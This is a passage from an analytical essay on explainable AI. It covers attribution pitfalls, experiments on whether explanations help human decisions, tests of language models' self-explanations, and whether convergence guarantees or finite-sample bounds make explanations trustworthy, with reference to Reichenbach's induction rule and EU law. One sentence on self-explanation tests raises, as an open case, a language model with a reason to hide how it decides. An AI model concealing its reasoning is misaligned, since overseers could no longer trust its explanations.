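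The nonzero scores are correct about the model, because its output changes if x₂ changes while x₁ stays the same. But it would be wrong to conclude that x₂ is associated with y, which is a claim about the data. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. A good model would use age to adjust the blood pressure reading, and a doctor who saw a high attribution for age might mistake age for a risk factor.

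The same mistake can affect an audit for discrimination. Suppose x₁ is a test score that is biased in favour of one group, and x₂ records group membership. The model uses x₂ to subtract the bias, so its outputs are the same on average for both groups, but an attribution method shows that it uses group membership. An auditor who looks only at the attributions would wrongly conclude that this model discriminates, and would miss the discrimination in the earlier case of the lender, whose model ignored race but treated people of different races differently.

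Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should give a feature a nonzero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. They consider this necessary for diagnosing models, making scientific discoveries and finding out what to change in the world. Their case is strong for scientific discovery but too general for diagnosis. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs, one of the needs Haufe and colleagues list, has to know that the model uses x₂. A method that met their condition would give x₂ a score of zero, even though removing it would spoil a perfect model.

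A convergence theorem would show that the weight on x₂ is not sampling noise. This could make the mistake about the data more likely, because a reader who has ruled out noise may assume that the weight must reflect a real association. To avoid the mistake, the reader needs to know how the features and the outcome are related in the data.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Testing usefulness requires comparing people who see an explanation with people who don't, and the choice of comparison group makes a large difference. Suppose people make the right decision 70% of the time alone, 80% with an AI's prediction, and 81% with the prediction and an explanation. The prediction and explanation together add 11 percentage points over no help, but the explanation contributes only one of them.

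*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pools experiments on classification tasks from 27 articles. On average, people given an AI's prediction and an explanation did better than people without support (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people given the prediction alone (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or examples) made no significant difference by itself.

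A small average effect can hide real differences between tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which an AI helped people classify texts. In the first, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved participants' accuracy at detecting deceptive texts. In the second, explanations hardly helped participants judge whether a text's sentiment was positive or negative.

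The paper explains the difference by calculating how much an ideal decision-maker could gain by adding the explanation to participants' unaided judgements. For sentiment, the possible gain was close to zero on both datasets. Readers learn little from a highlighted "awful" that they hadn't already noticed, whereas the signs of a deceptive text are harder to see. Without this calculation, a null result could also mean that participants ignored good information. The calculation also suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack.

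Explanations can also make people too willing to follow an AI. Haufe and colleagues cite an experiment by Gagan Bansal and others in which explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. If an AI is right 80% of the time, someone who accepts every recommendation is also right 80% of the time, while someone who accepts the correct ones and catches half the mistakes is right 90% of the time. An explanation that persuades the second person to accept everything lowers their accuracy to 80%, even if the explanation is faithful. Incorrect explanations can also cause problems. In an experiment with 136 participants, *Imperfections of XAI* (2025) found that they affected both how much people relied on the AI and how well the person and the AI performed together.

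### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Someone may want to understand a model without following its advice. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied this distinction in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), which reports preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants saw a linear model's estimates of apartment prices. The model used either two or eight features, and some participants could also see those features and their coefficients.

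Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were better at predicting its estimates. But participants who saw a model's coefficients were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

The coefficients in this result were the model itself, so they had no sampling error and were perfectly faithful, yet they still made people worse at catching mistakes. If an explanation from LIME or KernelSHAP failed in the same way, a convergence theorem could rule out noise as the reason, but people might still have misread the explanation, trusted it too much or already known what was in it.

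### Knowing when to hand over a task

Some benefits of explanations don't appear in a simple comparison of accuracy. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, ran two experiments in which domain experts made predictions for money and could delegate each one to an AI. Participants who were randomly chosen to receive an explanation of the AI's overall logic first judged their own ability more accurately, and as a result they delegated more often and more effectively. No test of faithfulness would detect this benefit, which came partly from what participants learned about themselves.

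*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* reports another indirect benefit, for people without medical training who read radiology reports. When both the AI and people without its help were wrong, seeing the explanation of the AI's incorrect prediction led people to the correct answer. The explanation may have given them enough detail to reject the prediction. However, judgements that start out wrong can only stay wrong or improve, so these cases alone would exaggerate the benefit. A fair estimate would also count the correct judgements that the explanations made wrong.

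Many studies measure trust instead of performance, but higher trust is a benefit only if the system is trustworthy. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reviews 20 papers on explainability with an average of 285 participants. Several found that explanations increased trust and reliance, particularly heatmaps in complex visual tasks. Others found that explanations slowed people down, increased their mental effort or left trust unchanged.

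People might also learn to use explanations better with practice, but they need to find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identifies ten studies that gave participants feedback during the main task, and some didn't include explanations. A null result from a short experiment without feedback is therefore weak evidence about how well a radiologist would use explanations after years of working with the same system.

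### Language models that explain themselves

Language models can explain their own answers in words, without a separate explanation algorithm. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these self-explanations help an observer predict what the explaining model will do next, using five other language models as observers.

The test covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. In one task, a model read a description of a patient, decided whether the patient had heart disease and explained its answer. An observer saw the description and the answer, then predicted the model's answer for a similar patient who differed in at most two features. It made this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, which also covered topics such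 as income, employee turnover and moral dilemmas.

The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for instance, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 points, or 33%. Across the 18 models, gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The average gain was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas.

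In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation misled all five observers into making the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models had special knowledge of themselves by replacing each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gains for the three strongest models in each family.

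| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better, but the borrowed ones achieved 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that a different model could supply, such as which symptoms usually point to heart disease. Mayne and colleagues attribute the rest to privileged self-knowledge and conclude that an outsider couldn't obtain it from the model's inputs and outputs. The experiment doesn't establish that, because the other model only had to match one answer. An outsider who had studied hundreds of the model's answers might have done as well.

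A language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and this sampling noise explains some of the observers' shortfall but not most of it. The researchers ran two of the models repeatedly and calculated the gain an observer would achieve if it always knew the model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, this gain was 77.8%, compared with the measured 35.6%. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%.

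A finite-sample bound could also show how precisely the test measures accuracy. If the 7,000 pairs were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would put the measured accuracy within about 1.5 percentage points of the true value with 90% confidence. The bound would apply to further pairs of the same kind, but not to a model with a reason to hide how it decides, a case Mayne and colleagues leave open. It also wouldn't apply to human observers, who may be better or worse than a language model at using the same explanation.

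Li combines a convergence theorem with a test of usefulness. In his system, language-model agents write explanations of a dataset, use them to make predictions and revise them until the prediction error settles. He proves that, under certain conditions, the process converges and finds every explanation in a defined set of good ones. He also reports more accurate predictions of customer losses, patient survival and clicks on a video platform. The theorem and the experiments support different claims, and the experiments measure the accuracy of the agent that makes the predictions. Testing whether doctors would make better decisions after reading the same explanations would require an experiment with doctors.

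## Whether a convergence guarantee is a meaningful standard

A regulator deciding which explanations of a lender's model to accept could require a proof of convergence. Ghidini makes the strongest case for this standard. Other researchers would ask for error rates, a better-defined problem or evidence that people understand the result.

### Convergence as correctness

Ghidini starts from the complaint that nobody can check an explanation without first defining what it should contain. Her remedy is to define the explanation as a statistical quantity. In her main example, the importance of feature j is

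Iⱼ = E[d(s(Xⱼ), s(X̃ⱼ))].

Here X̃ⱼ is an altered version of the feature, s is a summary of the model's output, d measures the difference between two summaries, and E is an average over the data. In the masking experiment, s is the model's decision, and d is 1 if masking the patch changes the decision and 0 if not.

Standard statistical tools then apply. The law of large numbers shows that the estimate converges, and the central limit theorem or repeated resampling of the data can give a confidence interval. Researchers can also simulate data with a known true value and measure how far an algorithm misses it. On this account, an explanation is wrong only if it fails to converge or is not close enough to the true value. Ghidini writes that this "completely eradicates the need for human studies".

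Her best argument is that people tend to approve of explanations that match what they expect to see. For a classifier of cats and dogs, they expect the explanation to highlight the animal. If the classifier actually relies on the sofa behind the cat, they will reject an accurate explanation and approve a misleading one. A researcher who has defined the quantity in advance can show that the explanation was right and the model behaves strangely, which is what a developer most needs to know.

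However, the definition leaves open how to alter the feature, what to summarise and what to average over. Ghidini considers this flexibility an advantage, but it means that 0.25 and 0.75 are both true explanations in the masking experiment, one for each replacement value. She also names LIME among the methods that usually lack theoretical analysis, although Garreau and his co-authors had already proved that it converges. LIME therefore meets much of her standard, yet with its default settings it converges to zero for a superpixel of uniform colour, even if the model relies on that superpixel.

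The same problem affects her suggestion to audit fairness by testing whether a sensitive attribute has zero importance. The lender's model, which uses neighbourhood but not race, would pass a test of marginal importance but could fail a test of conditional importance.

Ghidini concedes that one could also call an explanation good if people find it useful, and that measuring usefulness may require human participants. She lists an explanation's purpose and simplicity among the problems that statistics alone doesn't solve. Checking an estimate against a defined quantity therefore doesn't require human studies, but her argument doesn't remove the need for them in testing whether an explanation helps someone.

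### Reichenbach's rule and its rivals

A much older dispute shows how little a bare limit theorem guarantees. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that nobody can prove that patterns in past observations will continue. Reichenbach, in *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, accepted this but offered a practical reason to rely on such patterns. He compared it to the case of a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient, but is justified in operating because he knows that nothing else could.

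His rule estimates the long-run frequency as the frequency observed so far. If a coin has landed heads 5 times in 20 tosses, the estimate is 0.25. The world may be too disorderly for the frequency ever to settle. But if the frequency has a limit, then by the definition of a limit the estimate must eventually come within any chosen margin of it and stay there.

But infinitely many other rules converge to the same limit. One such rule adds 10/n to the observed frequency after n tosses. If the observed frequency is 0.25 after 20 tosses, this rule gives 0.75. The correction shrinks to zero as the tosses continue, so both rules approach the same limit, although they disagree at every finite stage. For any finite set of observations and any answer, some convergent rule gives that answer.

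Reichenbach knew about these rival rules. He replied that his own carried the smallest risk and that the choice mattered little, since all the rules eventually lead to the same value. This is not much help to someone who has to act after 20 tosses, when the rules may still give different values.

Later philosophers looked for requirements that would single out his rule. Salmon (1963), in *On Vindicating Induction*, argued that some rivals lead to contradictions. After 5 heads in 20 tosses, for example, the rule that adds 10/n estimates the frequency of heads as 0.75 and of tails as 1.25, but the two must add up to 1. Other rivals avoid this problem but give answers that depend on how one describes the outcomes. One such rule adds one imaginary observation of each possible colour. If 4 of 10 balls from an urn are red, it estimates the frequency of red as 5/12 when the colours are "red" and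 "not red", and 5/13 when they are "red", "blue" and "green". Salmon's requirement of linguistic invariance excludes such rules. Juhl instead examines what follows from requiring a rule to converge as fast as possible.

Explanation algorithms with the same limit can also converge at very different speeds, as the two versions of KernelSHAP did. A dishonest lender could exploit this. Suppose its program reports zero for race whenever it has drawn fewer than a billion samples, and the actual average of the samples after that. The program converges almost surely to the right value, so its guarantee is valid, but every explanation that an applicant receives could be false.

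A finite-sample bound prevents this because it constrains the answer at a sample size people can reach. In the masking experiment, 150 runs put the estimate within 0.1 of the true rate with 90% probability. A program that always returned zero after 150 runs would violate the bound whenever the true rate was above 0.1. Any two procedures that satisfy the bound differ by more than 0.2 at most 20% of the time, so the bound permits a much narrower range of rules.

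Explanation algorithms can offer such bounds because they draw their own samples. When a program masks patches by independent random draws, both the limit and a rate of convergence follow from how it makes those draws. Reichenbach could not assume that the world was orderly enough for a limit to exist, let alone that observations would approach it quickly. But a bound is useful in practice only if the required number of samples is small enough to run. LIME's bound requires about 10⁴⁹ samples, so it is no more useful to a user than a proof of convergence that gives no rate.

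Reichenbach defined probability as the limit of a frequency, so the limit was his target by definition. Ghidini defines explanations in a similar way. We can't determine whether her definition fits a particular user's question from a bound on the sampling error, even if that bound is practical to achieve.

### Error rates and severe tests

Watson, who co-created the explanation game, asks for more than convergence. He treats explanations as causal claims about why a model gave one output instead of another. If an explanation attributes a diagnosis to a patient's heart rate, it implies that the model would have given a different diagnosis for some other heart rate, and anyone with access to the model can test this.

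Watson argues that explanations should have to pass severe tests before we trust them, an idea he takes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a claim would probably pass it if true and probably fail it if false. Many explanation algorithms provide neither probability. He points out that a model at least has a record of accuracy on test data, whereas its explanations often have no comparable record.

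A finite-sample bound can supply the missing error rates, which a limit theorem alone does not give. Suppose someone claims that masking patch 1 changes the decision more than half the time, and we accept the claim if this happens in more than half of 150 runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, we have at most a 5% chance of accepting the claim if the true rate is 0.4 or lower, and at most a 5% chance of rejecting it if the true rate is 0.6 or higher.

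But precise estimates can still mislead if the explanation has the wrong form. Watson makes this point about methods such as LIME that fit a straight line to a curved function. Take the model f(x) = x³ − x and the input x = 0. The slope of the best-fitting line depends on how far the samples spread on each side of the input:

| Distance covered on each side | Slope of the best-fitting line |
|---|---|
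| 0.5 | −0.85 |
| 1 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 1.40 |

With enough evenly spread samples, the standard error of each slope becomes as small as we like. A user who saw only the last row would have a very precise estimate with the wrong sign for small changes in x.

Watson therefore suggests checking how each coefficient and its standard error vary with the size of the neighbourhood. If they vary sharply, the user should treat the fitted line with caution or abandon it. This takes many more model runs, but it can reveal a fault that repeated runs at one setting would not.

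He also hopes that severe testing will make it harder for a lender to pass off the use of race as the use of postcodes. When two features are strongly correlated, accurate error rates would show how hard it is to tell their effects apart. This is a good safeguard for claims about the population, but for claims about the model itself, an auditor with full access can avoid the difficulty by changing race and postcode separately.

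### Defining the problem first

Haufe and colleagues think the trouble starts before estimation, because designers often build an algorithm without stating the problem it should solve. They complain that the original LIME paper doesn't define which features are correct to highlight. LIME's output then becomes the definition of importance, so there is nothing else to compare it with.

They propose to reverse the order. Developers would first find out what users need to know and turn those needs into a formal problem. They would then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with known answers. They would consider robustness and other secondary qualities last. A convergence proof would be part of the mathematical analysis, where researchers could compare the limit with a target they had already chosen.

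Haufe and colleagues argue that no single explanation can tell a regulator whether a protected attribute unduly affects hiring decisions, a physician whether a clinical model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer which unused features to remove. A convergence theorem about which inputs affect the output might help the developer, but it wouldn't give the regulator or the physician the causal information they need.

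Stating the problem can also show that more samples will never solve it. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Amir-Hossein Karimi and others on recourse, the problem of finding the smallest change a person could make to obtain a different decision. Changing one thing in a person's life can change others, so the answer depends on how those things affect each other. Karimi and his co-authors showed that a general solution requires perfect knowledge of these causal relationships, which observational data alone can't provide. An algorithm might still converge on a recommendation, but proving that it converges would not supply the missing causal knowledge.

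The weakness of this approach is that a definition can be precise and still describe the wrong problem. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can readily prove that a formal problem captures what users meant, and they recommend seeking agreement among people from different disciplines and professions. Their own definition, which requires a statistical association with the outcome, doesn't suit a developer who wants to find unused features. The standard therefore still depends on human judgement, even if researchers evaluate the finished algorithm entirely by proof and simulation.

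### Coherence without a guarantee

People routinely accept explanations from one another without proof of correctness. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) base their account of successful explanation on this fact in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*. They call an explanation successful if it gives the user a coherent mental model, meaning an understanding of the AI that its further behaviour doesn't contradict. Correctness makes coherence more likely, but they don't consider it necessary.

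Their strongest argument is that users can misunderstand a correct explanation by adding their own assumptions. Suppose a model classifies a picture of a cat as a carnivore, and an explanation correctly reports that the model detected whiskers. A user will probably assume that it detected the cat's whiskers, but it may have mistaken blades of grass for whiskers. In that case, she will be surprised when the model gives the same output for a picture with similar grass and no whiskers. Reducing the sampling error would not prevent this misunderstanding, because the reported information was already correct.

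Jacovi and colleagues recommend that explanations also state what caused the model to detect the concept and how its output would change without that cause. Users should be able to test their understanding on new cases and revise it if they find a contradiction. On this view, a contradiction is a normal part of explaining something and not a sign that the explanation has failed.

They also reinterpret several common tests of faithfulness as searches for contradictions. For example, asking people to predict a model's output tests whether their understanding conflicts with what the model does. A wrong prediction shows that there is a conflict, but not necessarily where it comes from.

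A user can keep a mistaken understanding simply because she has checked too few cases. In Watson and Floridi's example, a bank approves anyone who is white or wealthy. If a user believes that it approves only the wealthy, only the approval of a poor white applicant would contradict her. If 1% of cases are like this, she has a 37% chance of seeing none among 100 random cases. She would need 230 cases for a 90% chance of finding at least one.

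Jacovi and colleagues leave society or regulators to decide how long such a search should last. The calculation for the bank is a simple finite-sample bound, so their standard still uses statistical guarantees, but applies them to the user's understanding instead of the algorithm's output. The fact that people accept unproven explanations is also weak evidence that they should, especially when a lender has something to hide.

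### Requiring both proof and understanding

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as "provably correct" information that measurably contributes to someone's understanding, given a particular audience, context and goal. In one of the paper's scenarios, an ambulance driver asks a traffic management system for the safest way through a junction. A wrong answer could cause a crash, and a correct answer that the driver can't quickly understand would be almost as unhelpful.

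Leue and colleagues' idea of provable correctness is more demanding than convergence, because one must be able to deduce the explanation from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings. This suits software that engineers build from a specification, and Leue and colleagues write about software systems in general. Neural networks rarely come with a specification of why they should give each output. We can try to deduce facts from a network's parameters, but verification still takes too much computation for the largest models. Leue and colleagues also acknowledge that models of a system's surroundings involve simplifications, which makes it hard for those models to be completely correct.

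The proposal is more convincing as a standard for good explanations than as a definition of "explanation". A false explanation is still an explanation, and the paper concedes that the added requirements are not strictly necessary. Its evidence is two invented traffic scenarios, which illustrate why both requirements matter but don't test whether a real system can meet them.

### What law and official guidance ask for

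European law has so far considered explanations from the recipient's perspective. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

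The Court held that the customer had a right to an explanation, in a concise and intelligible form, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The word "actually" implies that the explanation must be faithful, while the other requirements concern whether a person can understand it.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A lender can find this out by rerunning its model with the changed data. Even an exact Shapley value may not provide this information, because of the impossibility theorems for attributions.

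Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a similar right when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, significantly affects them. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It is unclear whether people can already rely on Article 86, because it covers only high-risk systems but is in a different chapter from the main duties on developers.

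Neither the judgment nor Article 86 mentions convergence. A lender could use a finite-sample bound as evidence that the reasons it gives don't change at random between runs. If two runs produced contradictory lists of reasons for the same applicant, the lender would struggle to claim that both described the principles it had actually applied.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates the two requirements more explicitly in its voluntary guidance, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Under one principle, explanations should be understandable to their intended audience. Under another, accuracy, they should correctly reflect how the system produced its output. A convergence theorem could support a claim of accuracy if the limit describes the relevant part of the system's process, but it would not be evidence that the audience understands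 the result.

### Four possible roles for a guarantee

A convergence guarantee might be sufficient for a good explanation, necessary for one, a useful check, or irrelevant. It is sufficient only if the value the algorithm converges to is exactly what the user wants to know. An engineer can use 150 runs to get a good answer about how often masking patch 1 with average brightness changes the decision, but a doctor can't use them to find out whether the model identified a tumor for a sound medical reason.

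A guarantee is also not necessary for every kind of explanation. Verified sufficient sets and TreeSHAP don't rely on sampling, and an applicant who wants to know whether £1,000 more income would have changed the decision needs only one more run of the model. The case for requiring a guarantee is stronger when random sampling determines the reasons a lender gives an applicant. Even then, the error only needs to be small enough for the purpose, and a lender can gather good evidence of this from repeated runs or a stopping rule, without a theorem.

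The best evidence that convergence guarantees are irrelevant comes from experiments on people. In the study of apartment prices, for example, seeing the model's coefficients made participants worse at catching its large mistakes, even though the coefficients were exact. But sampling noise is sometimes a problem, as it was for LIME on some tabular datasets, and developers who ignore it may blame the method or the user for an error that more samples would fix.

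A guarantee is therefore most defensible as a check. A theorem makes a much better check if it specifies the limit, so people can compare it with their question before they run anything, and if the required sample size is practical, so they can control the error. An auditor could ask a lender to state the question its explanation answers, the quantity its algorithm converges to, and the error at the number of samples it uses. Suppose the lender says that its explanations show applicants whether a slightly higher income would help, and that the algorithm converges to Shapley values. Unless the lender can show that its model is simple enough for those values to answer that question, the auditor can reject the claim without checking the sampling error.
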